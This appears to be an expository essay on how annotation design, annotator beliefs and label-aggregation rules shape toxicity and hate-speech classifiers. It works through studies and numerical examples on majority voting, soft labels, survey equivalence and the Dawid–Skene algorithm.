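The choice of test labels had a clearer effect. Single-screen test labels gave the best scores for hate speech and poor scores for offensive language, whichever layout a model had trained on. A company could thus raise its reported score by changing the screen people use to label the test set, without changing the model.

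### Asking about features and asking about a rule

Changing the question can affect labels more than changing the layout. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared two ways of finding out whether something breaks a rule. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each, they collected 2,000 photographs or comments and recruited annotators through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

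Twenty people per item said only whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule, counting a violation whenever an annotator had reported at least one feature. Another twenty people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and named the features that justified their answer. Logically, both methods should yield the same violations.

People were more likely to report a banned feature than a violation. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for comments and clothing, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. When Balagopalan and colleagues tested each item separately, the share of items with a significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals.

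The figure for comments is weak evidence by itself. At the significance level the researchers used, chance alone could make as many as 5% of the comments look different. But twenty answers per method are too few to detect a shift of a few points in a single comment. The main evidence that the question matters for comments is the significant difference in the average over all 2,000.

The difference may arise because people who know the rule also know what the judgement is for. Balagopalan and colleagues checked this by telling a third group the purpose (for instance, judging whether a comment was "respectful") before asking about the features. For comments, the share of items whose answers differed significantly from the rule-based ones rose to about 10%, when it should have fallen if this explanation were right.

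Part of the gap may come from combining three answers into one. If annotators wrongly report each feature 5% of the time, independently, they will report at least one in 14% of harmless items. Combining answers can't easily explain why people who didn't know the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. But people who knew the rule were naming features to justify a verdict, and had little reason to tick any after answering "no violation". Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer would amount to a false accusation.

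They then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on held-out answers to the rule question. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate in all four settings and flagged more items that people had judged acceptable. On average, using feature labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the training data. For comments, switching a small language model from feature labels to rule labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature labels and switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. The comment models' results varied a good deal between training runs, and some statistical tests found no significant difference for them.

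Models trained on labels from annotators who reported too many violations also predicted too many, as one would expect if models copy their labels. However, Balagopalan and colleagues did not report whether the models trained on feature labels outperformed the others when tested on feature labels, so some of those models' disadvantage could come from feature labels being harder to learn.

The bus company could ask labellers "Is this post rude?" or "Does this post break our rules?" If moderators will remove whatever the model flags, the second question is closer to the decision the model will influence. A researcher who wants to count rude posts would need the first. Balagopalan and colleagues list Perspective API among systems that apply answers about features to decisions about rules.

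### Guidelines that invite opinions and guidelines that impose one

Annotators may read the same question as a request for their own opinion or as an instruction to apply someone else's. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call guidelines *descriptive* if they encourage annotators to give their own views and *prescriptive* if they tell annotators to apply one specified view. Descriptive labels work like survey answers and suit a researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech vary, while prescriptive labels suit a platform that wants a model to enforce its content policy. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets had aimed at neither, so their labels don't show a clear range of opinions or follow one consistent policy.

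In one experiment, researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. Agreement within each group, measured by Fleiss' kappa (which corrects for the agreement expected by chance among a group of annotators), was 0.20 for personal feelings, 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

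The low agreement under the short definition matters most for existing datasets. Annotators given that definition were asked to apply criteria, but they agreed with each other no more than people reporting their feelings did, and disagreements within each group tended to be about the same posts. The annotators had apparently relied on their own views. The bus company's one-sentence definition of toxicity would probably have a similar effect.

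The kind of guideline also changes what a model can learn. With descriptive guidelines, P(y|x) is roughly the share of the annotator pool that holds a certain opinion of the text. Detailed prescriptive guidelines move P(y|x) towards 0 or 1 for most texts, and the model approximates the policy as the annotators understood it. Prescriptive guidelines also make disagreement easier to interpret. A split vote means that somebody misread the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the company can act on either, whereas under descriptive guidelines it may equally be a real difference of opinion.

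Even very long guidelines leave gaps. Röttger and colleagues mention a 300-page document for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower leaked in 2021. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five things a definition of hate speech should settle: which groups can be targets, whether socially dominant groups count, whether the speaker's identity matters, what kind of negative reference is required, and what harm might follow. The paper classifies "They should lock you up!" as a threat but not hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a protected group. Adding a slur for that group would make it hate speech.

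Khurana and colleagues found that most of the datasets they examined are meant to train yes-or-no classifiers, which calls for prescriptive labels, but that many rely on loose definitions. One example is the corpus that Kern's and Röttger's teams both took their tweets from. Its definition doesn't say which groups can be targets, so annotators had to decide for themselves.

Usually, no one can reconstruct annotators' decisions afterwards. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators seldom record which guideline they applied to which text, and proposes that they store the guideline with the label. A developer could then find the labels that depend on a disputed clause and revise only those.

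Instructions can also lead annotators to rely more on their own experience. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 annotators followed a procedure meant to draw out their lived experience, and 44 served as controls. The first group's ratings of harm were higher on average (3.12 against 2.78) and more varied (an average entropy of 2.05 bits per item against 1.88). The difference appeared among people with and without relevant lived experience. A model trained on the first group's ratings would have learned to predict higher harm ratings for the same texts.

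### Position in the queue and suggested answers

Annotators' answers may change as they work through a task. Kern and colleagues found that each question in their two-pass layouts received fewer yes answers when it came in the second pass, and they suspected fatigue. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation by one of Kern's co-authors, includes a study in which annotators became slightly less likely to call a text hateful or offensive as they finished more texts.

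The effect of this drift on a model depends on the order in which the company shows the texts to annotators. If every annotator sees them in a random order, the drift slightly lowers the label probability for all texts, and the model becomes a little more lenient. If everyone reads them from oldest to newest, the drift lowers the label probability for the newest ones. This error is systematic, and a model could learn to treat recent topics as milder than they are.

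*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a possible sign of inattention among three annotators who labelled sentiment in batches. At first they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth and seventh batches the average was between 1.7 and 1.9, with the clearest increase in two of the three annotators. Agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. A batch with more texts of one kind would also produce longer runs, so they don't prove inattention on their own.

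Some companies now show annotators a label suggested by a language model and ask them to correct it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed suggestions presented as the work of an AI system. They corrected fewer when they had to supply the right value as well as report the error. Annotators who described themselves as more sceptical of AI judged the suggestions more accurately. Uncorrected suggestions are a particular problem for training because a language model's mistakes tend to be systematic.

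### Language models and the same tweets

Researchers increasingly use language models to label text. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label Kern's 3,000 tweets. They kept the definitions constant but varied whether a model received the two questions together (in either order) or separately, whether it received one tweet at a time or six, and whether it had to state its confidence. They ran each of the 12 resulting designs three times.

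The models mostly gave the same labels when a design was repeated, with a median kappa of 0.91. When the design changed and the model stayed the same, the median fell to 0.76. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. The choice of model contributed more to this spread than the design did, but for offensive language the design mattered more. GPT-5.4 was the most consistent of the seven models across designs, with a mean kappa of 0.84.

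Reiter and colleagues compared these shifts with those among Kern's human annotators, leaving out the designs that asked for confidence because no human layout had done so. The standard deviation of the hate-speech rate across designs was 5.1 percentage points for the language models and 2.7 for people, though this comparison is rough because the human and machine designs weren't identical. The effects also differed in direction, which is more informative. Asking both questions together lowered the rate of offensive-language labels by about 6 points among people and raised it by almost 3 among the models. Presenting tweets in batches of six raised the hate-speech rate for three models and lowered it for four. A company therefore can't predict how a layout will affect its language model's labels by testing the layout on people or on another model.

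Such effects probably arise partly because these models process text from left to right. Li (2025), in *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation*, argues that this makes them sensitive to the order in which a prompt lists the labels, much as survey respondents are sensitive to the order of the answers. Reiter and colleagues did not train classifiers on their labels, so it is unclear how much of the variation would carry over to a model trained on them.

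### How often papers describe the labelling

To find out which labelling process a classifier approximates, readers have to rely on what its developers wrote down. Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) read 164 papers on classifying Twitter data for *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* and found that new human labels had been collected for 74 of them.

| Detail | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Who the annotators were | 56 of 74 (76%) |
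| How many annotators took part | 41 of 74 (55%) |
| Whether several people labelled the same items | 40 of 74 (54%) |
| Definitions or examples given to annotators | 32 of 74 (43%) |
| Training with feedback | 11 of 74 (15%) |
| Link to the labelled data | 8 of 74 (11%) |

Of the remaining 42 papers in the row on definitions, 35 gave no information about instructions and seven gave annotators only the question. In 37 papers, several people labelled the same items, and 26 of those papers reported a measure of agreement. When details are missing, a reader can't tell whether annotators were giving their own opinions or applying a policy, though the omission doesn't prove that the work was careless. The audit didn't cover the layout of the screen.

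A larger, more recent audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the gap persists. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. On a hand-checked sample, the model agreed with the final answers about as well as human readers agreed with one another. Papers described how annotators were recruited for 90% of the tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34% and mentioned annotator training for 19%. These figures may overstate how well papers document annotation, because the search favoured papers that mention it in their titles or abstracts. Papers on subjective matters such as hate speech were not systematically better documented than the rest. Reporting was improving before leading conferences in the field introduced a reporting checklist in 2022,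 and it improved more slowly afterwards.

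## How annotators differ and how their labels are combined

Two companies could ask the same question on the same labelling screen and still collect different labels because they hired different annotators. If some annotators consistently read certain posts differently from others, a model can learn whichever reading is most common in its training data. That depends on who the company hires and how it combines their answers into one label for each post.

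### Dialect, beliefs and demographic traits

African American English is a group of dialects common among Black Americans, though others speak it too. Some of its everyday words sound rude to people who don't speak it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used a program to estimate how likely each tweet in two large labelled collections was to be in African American English. The estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

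They then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on "offensive" labels flagged 46.3% of the dialect tweets that annotators had not called offensive, but only 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. Its accuracy did not reveal this problem, since it matched the labels on 94.3% of the dialect tweets and 87.5% of the others. Together, these figures imply that at least 87% of the dialect tweets were labeled "offensive", so a classifier could score well by flagging nearly all of them. The wrong flags contradicted the annotators' labels, and may have come from using the dialect's vocabulary as a cue.

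The correlations alone don't show that annotators misjudged the dialect, because the tweets collected in it may have contained more insults. An experiment by Sap and colleagues is better evidence. They gave 1,351 of the tweets to new annotators, five per tweet in each of three versions of the task. Annotators who saw only the tweet answered yes 42.5% of the time when asked whether a dialect tweet could offend anyone. This fell to 33.1% when annotators were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were encouraged to think about the writer's likely race. Some of them may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the tweets were the same in all three versions, so part of the original label came from what annotators assumed about the writer.

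Annotators' labels also vary with their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words that weren't aimed at anyone. The table gives correlations between annotators' attitudes and their average ratings.

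| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts rated racist | Anti-Black posts rated offensive | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | −0.51 | none found |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | 0.45 | none found |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | −0.21 | 0.25 |

Conservative annotators were thus more lenient than liberal ones about the anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing. A single strictness score for each annotator would not capture this difference.

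Race made much less difference. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts as slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations). The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found those posts, or in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to rate the dialect posts as more offensive than Black annotators did.

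Squaring the correlation between a trait and the ratings gives the share of the variation in ratings that the trait accounts for. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts. The gap of 0.30 standard deviations between Black and white annotators, in a sample that was 13% Black and 85% white, accounts for about 1%. The gap between women and men accounts for between 2% and 3%. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. These figures are for ratings averaged over five posts, and a person's rating of a single post would be harder to predict. A company that balances its annotators by race and gender may therefore still have a pool whose beliefs are heavily skewed in one direction.

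A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, found associations in the same directions for anti-Black posts. It also found that conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive. Sap and colleagues compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of the other annotators. They call this comparison a pilot, and the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The comparison doesn't show that the people who labelled Perspective's training data held racist beliefs, because nobody measured this.

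### Whether classifiers inherit stereotypes

A classifier might also learn its annotators' views of particular groups. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) looked for this in three studies, reported in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*. They used a psychological theory in which stereotypes vary mainly along two dimensions, warmth (how friendly a group seems) and competence (how capable it seems).

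In the first study, 857 American adults rated the warmth and competence of a typical member of each of eight groups, including immigrants and Muslims, on 8-point scales. They then judged whether each of 56 posts from the social network Gab was hate speech. The researchers had picked posts that earlier annotators disagreed about. For each extra point of competence that annotators gave a group, they assigned 3.0% more hate-speech labels to posts about it, or about 23% more across the full scale. Warmth ratings made no significant difference.

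The second study used the whole Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts that 18 research assistants had labelled. The assistants were thoroughly trained but still disagreed a good deal. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23. Nobody had recorded these annotators' stereotypes, so the researchers measured how closely each group's name is associated with words for warmth and competence in a numerical model of Wikipedia's language.

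Annotators disagreed less about posts that mentioned groups with higher competence scores, and the majority label for those posts was less often "hate speech". A score 0.1 higher went with 54% lower odds of a hate-speech label; the highest score was 0.22, for "man". In the first study, by contrast, higher perceived competence went with more hate-speech labels. Davani and colleagues suggest that trained annotators may be more alert to attacks on common targets of hate, or that Gab users may attack those groups more often. If the second explanation is right, the labels need not contain any stereotype.

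In the third study, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the corpus, each 100 times on a different random 80% of the posts. They counted false positives, which are posts that a classifier labeled as hate speech but the majority of annotators did not. All three kinds produced more false positives for groups with lower competence scores. The association was strongest for the language model BERT, with 20.3% fewer false positives per point of competence, though a full point is hard to interpret because no group scored above 0.22 in the second study. For missed hate speech, the direction of the association varied by classifier.

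The third study is weak evidence that classifiers inherit stereotypes from annotators. If the majority labels contained a stereotype and a classifier copied them perfectly, it would produce no false positives, because a false positive is a prediction that disagrees with the label. Two of the classifiers had also been trained on large collections of text before they received any labels, and could have picked up stereotypes there. The third classifier, which had no such earlier training, showed the weakest association. That fits this explanation, but the labels or the mix of posts would still have to account for the association that remained. A more direct test would train one classifier on labels from annotators who consider a group competent and another on labels from annotators who don't, then compare their predictions for the same posts.

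### What a vote does to the target

Suppose that 60% of the bus company's annotators would call a post toxic. If the company asks n of them at random, with n odd, the chance that the majority says "toxic" is

Σ C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of n. For three annotators this is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 64.8%. For five it is 68.3%, and for 101 it is about 98%. A model trained on majority labels with cross-entropy would aim for whichever of these figures matches the size of the panel, although the post and the pool are the same each time.

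Other rules move the target further, such as the one in the last column of the table, which gives a post the label if at least two of five annotators choose it.

| Share of the pool that would say yes | Majority of three | Majority of five | At least two of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 47.2% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 66.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 91.3% |
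| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

A majority vote pushes every share away from 50%. If a model trained on majorities of five gives a post a score of 0.16, a moderator might conclude that hardly anyone would object to it, when 30% of the pool would. With a threshold of 0.5, an ideal model would still make the same decisions as one trained on the individual answers. Under the two-vote rule, its decisions would differ, because a post passes the threshold once about 31% of the pool would say yes.

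Voting can also produce inconsistent labels even when each annotator applies a consistent standard. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two posts that contain the same offensive phrase but go to different annotators. Most of the first group object to the phrase and most of the second do not, so only the first post gets the label "hate speech". A model trained on both posts then receives contradictory examples.

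### Beating the annotators on GoEmotions

GoEmotions kept an emotion as a label if at least two annotators chose it. Five annotators tagged "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One chose approval and relief, another approval and desire, a third excitement and joy, a fourth admiration, and the fifth gratitude. Only approval was chosen twice, so it became the label.

The two annotators who chose approval each have a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1 against that label, so their F1 is 0.67. The other three have an F1 of 0. A model that outputs "approval" has an F1 of 1, higher than all five annotators. The comment would have had no label if either of the two who chose approval had been left out.

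Kucharski compared each GoEmotions annotator with the consensus and found that most matched it poorly. The GoEmotions team's model had an F1 of only 0.46, but this was higher than the scores of 87% of the annotators.

The comparison favours anything that reliably gives the most common answer, so it doesn't show that the model understands emotion better than most people do. For the post that 60% of the pool would call toxic, a program that always answers "toxic" will match the majority of five annotators 68% of the time. A sixth annotator from the same pool, who will answer "toxic" only 60% of the time, will match that majority 54% of the time. The program does better without having any more insight into the post, because it always gives the likeliest majority answer while the annotator gives an opinion.

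A model would understand the emotion in a comment better than the annotators only if it got closer to what the writer felt. If the person who had been waiting since September was grateful, the annotator who chose gratitude was right but scored 0. We can't tell from the labels whether the writer was grateful, because they record only what readers thought.

Kucharski also notes that the model did poorly on other emotion datasets until the team trained it further on labels from those datasets. The model may have learned patterns specific to one labelling process, but differences in the datasets' texts and categories could also explain the result. He suggests that developers decide openly whether they want to reproduce one expert's judgement, a consensus, or the full range of opinion.

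### Keeping the separate answers

Soft labels, such as "0.6 toxic" for the bus post, are the simplest way to preserve the spread of annotators' judgments. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) used soft labels to train two language models on hate speech, abuse of chatbots, irony, and stance on controversial topics.

They made the soft labels with softmax, a function that raises e to the power of each number in a list and divides each result by the sum of the results. For a vote of three to two, softmax applied directly to the counts gives 0.73 and 0.27, while simple proportions would give 0.60 and 0.40.

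In all eight comparisons, training on soft labels brought the models' output closer to the annotators' distribution than training on majority labels did. In seven of the eight, it also improved macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, which Muscato and colleagues measured against the majority labels. The largest gains were on the Gab posts, where BERT's macro-F1 rose from 48 to 71. However, the BERT model trained on majority labels had failed to learn the task. Its accuracy of 91.5% and macro-F1 of 47.8 are what a model would score on those posts if it never flagged anything. The irony results are a fairer test, and there macro-F1 rose less, from 67 to 69 for one model and from 57 to 61 for the other.

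A soft label shows how many annotators said yes but not which ones. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran's design keeps this information by giving a model one output per annotator. A shared network turns the post into a list of 768 numbers, and a small separate layer for each annotator uses those numbers to predict that annotator's answer. In training, the model's loss on a post is the sum of its losses for the annotators who labelled it, so each annotator's layer learns from that person's labels while the shared network learns from everyone's. For a new post, the model predicts every annotator's answer, and the developer can report the predictions separately or combine them by vote.

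On the Gab corpus, a vote among the 18 predicted answers matched the majority label with an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models did worse, at 53.5, probably because each had too few examples. They took 158 minutes to train, compared with 22 for the shared design. The spread of the predicted answers matched real disagreement among annotators better than standard measures of a model's confidence did, so a forum could use the spread to choose which posts to send to a moderator.

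The design needs many labels from each annotator. GoEmotions had 82 annotators, some of whom had labelled very little, and the shared design beat ordinary training on only two of six emotions. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, though the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, reduce the number of outputs by grouping annotators who tend to agree. They compute the agreement between each pair of annotators on the texts that both labelled, sort the annotators into a few groups, and combine the labels within each group. The model has one output per group. They report better results than with majority labels or one output per annotator, across 40 datasets in 18 languages. But they scored the models against majority labels, so we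 can't tell from the results whether the models preserved the views of a minority group.

A developer can also choose whose answers count. Belay and colleagues describe jury learning, a method from 2022 that models each annotator using details such as gender, race, education and politics. It selects jurors from different groups, in a mix the developer has to choose openly, and combines their predicted answers into one verdict. Suppose again that 30% of group A and 90% of group B would call a post toxic. The model predicts "not toxic" for a typical member of A and "toxic" for a typical member of B. A jury of three As and two Bs would leave the post up, and a jury of two As and three Bs would flag it.

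A jury's quality depends on how well the model predicts its members' answers, and race or gender alone is a weak predictor of one person's answers. That person's past answers are more useful. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 people which values, such as humility or tradition, they saw in social media posts, and found little agreement. The researchers then adapted a language model to each person using a small number of that person's ratings. The correlation between the model's predictions and the person's other ratings was 66% higher than the correlation between different people's ratings, and 28% higher than the correlation between a person's ratings and the consensus. The second comparison is more convincing because a consensus averages out some of the noise in individual ratings.

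### Scoring a model against people

Even a model that predicts each annotator's answer separately can look bad if its developer tests it against majority labels. *Survey equivalence* scores a classifier against individual annotators' answers and expresses its performance as a number of annotators. The evaluator sets aside one annotator's answer to each post and measures how well the classifier predicts it, then predicts the same answers from one other annotator, from the majority of three others, and so on, until the human panel does as well as the classifier.

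Suppose 80% of the pool would call each post in one half of the forum's posts toxic, and 20% would call each post in the other half toxic. One annotator's label then matches another's 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The majority vote of three annotators matches a held-out annotator's label 74% of the time, and the majority vote of five matches it 77% of the time. A classifier that matches it 74% of the time is therefore as accurate as the majority vote of three. No classifier that sees only the text can exceed 80%, because a fifth of the pool disagrees with the majority on every post. A developer who knew only the 74% figure might spend months trying to reach 95%. The comparison depends on the pool, however. If the annotators all dislike a dialect, a classifier that performs as well as the majority vote of five will reproduce that dislike.

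Some of the disagreement in such a test comes from accidental errors. The disagreement deconvolution, which Gordon and colleagues applied to toxicity labels, tries to remove these first, using evidence of how often people contradict themselves when they see the same item twice.

In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose annotators record the opposite of their settled opinion 10% of the time, and 26% of the answers to a post are "toxic". If s is the share of annotators whose settled opinion is "toxic", then 0.26 = 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s), so s is 0.20. If only 10% of the answers had been "toxic", s would be 0, and all the apparent disagreement would have come from recording errors. The evaluator then scores the classifier against the settled opinions. A classifier that calls the post with 26% "toxic" answers "not toxic" agrees with 80% of the annotators, although it would be counted as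 fully correct against the majority label.

### Several truths, or mistakes

Chew and colleagues divide labelling error into three parts. When each text has one true label, they write the error of annotator i on text j on occasion t as

ε_ijt = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt.

Here β_j represents the difficulty of the text, ρ_i the annotator's lasting tendencies, and σ_ijt passing conditions such as tiredness. When a task has several defensible readings, these errors are departures from the annotator's own reading of it.

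They propose a test for whether a dataset has one truth or several, and apply it to VariErr, whose four annotators later reviewed the pooled answers. The test models the chance that a reviewer accepts an answer, and splits the variation in this chance among the text, the person who gave the answer, the reviewer, and the pairing of the two people. If there is one truth, the text should matter far more than the people. If there are several, the person who gave the answer and the pairing should matter far more than the text, because people who read things alike will accept each other's answers.

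The estimated variances were 0.94 for the text, 1.16 for the reviewer, 0.02 for the person who gave the answer and 0.23 for the pairing of the two people. Chew and colleagues conclude that several truths describe VariErr better, but the result is mixed by their own criterion. The text doesn't dominate, but it matters much more than the pairing or the person who gave the answer. The reviewer variance is the largest, but it reflects how readily each person accepts answers in general, which can differ even when there is one truth. In four of the 16 pairings, people reviewed their own answers, which could explain some of the pairing effect. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that shared shortcuts or shared training could also make certain people agree.

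If each text in a task has one correct answer, they advise spending money on clearer instructions and on resolving ambiguous texts. If several answers can be correct, they advise learning more about the annotators and keeping their separate answers.

Some disagreement is error, so keeping every answer also keeps the errors. In VariErr, a typical annotator later rejected about 7% of their own answers, and this share varied widely among the four annotators. In the first of the stereotype studies, Davani and colleagues removed 371 of 1,228 recruits for failing quality checks. The checks included two posts written to be unmistakably hateful and one that was purely informational. The researchers got similar results when they included those people, but a dataset without such checks could contain many careless labels.

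Suppose everyone in the pool thinks a post is harmless, but each annotator presses the wrong button 5% of the time. Voting is the better rule for this post, because the majority of five will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time, while soft labels will train the model to give the post a score of 0.05. If 30% of the pool sincerely objects to another post, soft labels preserve that figure, while a vote of five has only a 16% chance of recording an objection. The stored answers may be four to one in both cases, so a developer can't tell from them which rule to use.

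Asking the same people again would help, especially if they also explain their answers, because someone who gives a different answer two months later may have corrected a mistake or changed their mind. Statistical methods such as the Dawid–Skene model estimate each annotator's error rate without asking anyone twice, but they assume that every text has one true label.

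## When a model can be more accurate than its annotators

A model trained to predict its annotators' labels can be right more often than the annotators. This is the best reason to doubt that classifiers merely imitate people. The comparison requires a task where labels can be right or wrong. Suppose the bus company defines a toxic post as one that breaks a certain rule, and the rule is so clear that every post either breaks it or doesn't. The company's lawyers can always find the correct label by studying a post for an hour, but the annotators have only ten seconds.

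### Mistakes that cancel out

Suppose annotators mislabel one post in five at random. A toxic post then gets the label "toxic" with probability 0.8, and a harmless post gets it with probability 0.2. In both cases the correct label is the more probable one, which is true for any error rate below one half. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would score every toxic post 0.8 and every harmless post 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it would classify every post correctly, even though only 80% of its training labels were correct.

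The model can do this because it pools the labels of similar posts. If it treats five posts as alike, and all five have the same correct answer, the majority of their labels will be right 94% of the time. With eleven such posts, the figure is 99%. Nobody has to label the same post twice, but the company needs more posts than it would with perfect labels.

On a test set labelled by the same annotators, a model that is always right scores only 80%. To find out whether the model is more accurate than the annotators, the company would need the lawyers' answers for a sample of posts.

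With more than two categories, the correct label can remain the most probable even when most labels are wrong. Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about the dangers of advanced AI, mentions an experiment in which neural networks learned to read the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset well from twenty noisy labels for every correct one. Davis first wrote "twenty wrong labels" and explained the correction in the comments. With twenty wrong labels for every correct one, at least one wrong digit would be more common than the correct digit. Noisy labels are different because some of them are correct by chance. Suppose images of a zero get the correct label 10 times and a random digit 200 times. About 20 of the random labels will also be correct, so "0" appears about 30 times and each wrong digit about 20 times. Only about one label in seven is correct,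 but a model that outputs the most probable label will read the zeros correctly.

### Mistakes that training makes worse

Suppose the annotators wrongly flag 60% of the harmless posts in one dialect as toxic, perhaps because they mistake some of its everyday words for insults. "Toxic" is then the most probable label for these posts, so a classifier that recognises the dialect and outputs the most probable label will flag nearly all of them. More labels from the same annotators will not help. If the annotators had wrongly flagged 40%, the same classifier would have flagged almost none.

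The company could miss this if it looked only at overall accuracy. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 posts are harmless posts in the dialect, and the annotators mislabel 60 of these and 45 of the other 900, for 105 mistakes in total. An ideal classifier trained on labels like these would avoid the 45 mistakes on the other posts but get all 100 dialect posts wrong. The company could truthfully say that its model is more accurate than its annotators, 90% against 89.5%, although the model treats speakers of the dialect much worse than the annotators did.

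The jump from 60% to 100% comes from the threshold. The model's score for these posts would be about 0.6, which reproduces the annotators' error without enlarging it.

Whether a model can be more accurate than its annotators depends on how their errors vary with the text. If every post has the same chance of a wrong label, and that chance is below one half, the most probable label is always correct. If the chance varies with the text, annotators can have a low average error rate and still mislabel most posts of a certain kind. Some variation does not harm an ideal classifier. For example, if annotators mislabel 10% of short posts and 30% of long ones, the correct label is still the more probable one for both.

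To learn the annotators' systematic mistakes, the model also has to tell the affected posts from the others. If the annotators were reacting to the writers' profile pictures, which the model never sees, their mistakes would be systematic but would look random from the text alone, and they could cancel out. A more capable model may do better on hard posts but also recognise more of the cues that mislead its annotators, so we can't tell in advance whether it will be more accurate.

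### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Companies can try to remove errors before training by giving more weight to reliable annotators. But to measure reliability they need the correct answers, which are what they are trying to find. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published an algorithm that estimates both. It starts with a guess at the answers, uses them to estimate each annotator's accuracy, uses the accuracies to improve the answers, and repeats the last two steps. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, set out the steps for yes-or-no labels and extended the method.

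Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal label the same 1,000 posts, half of which are toxic. Ann is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Cal are each right 70% of the time, but the company sees only their answers. All three agree on 470 posts, Ann disagrees with the other two on 110, Ben on 210 and Cal on 210.

1. The algorithm starts by treating the majority vote as the truth.
2. It compares each annotator with the vote. Ann matches it on 890 posts, so her estimated accuracy is 89%. Ben and Cal match it on 790 each, or 79%.
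3. It uses these accuracies to work out how likely each post is to be toxic. Take a post that Ben and Cal call toxic and Ann calls harmless. If the post is toxic, the chance of these three answers is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.069. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.039. Toxic and harmless posts are equally common here, so the probability that the post is toxic is 0.069/(0.069 + 0.039), or 64%.
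4. It estimates the accuracies again, now counting that post as 64% toxic and 36% harmless, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

| Round | Ann's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Cal's | Chance the post is toxic if only Ann calls it harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Second | 88% | 75% | 54% |
| Third | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Fourth | 89% | 73% | 47% |
| Last | 95% | 70% | 22% |

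The algorithm recovers the annotators' true accuracies and uses Ann's label even when both of the others disagree with her. Its labels are 95% accurate, compared with 89% for the majority vote. The evidence that Ann is more accurate is how often each pair agrees. She agrees with each of the others on 68% of the posts, while Ben and Cal agree with each other on only 58%. If the three make their mistakes independently, the natural explanation is that Ann is right more often.

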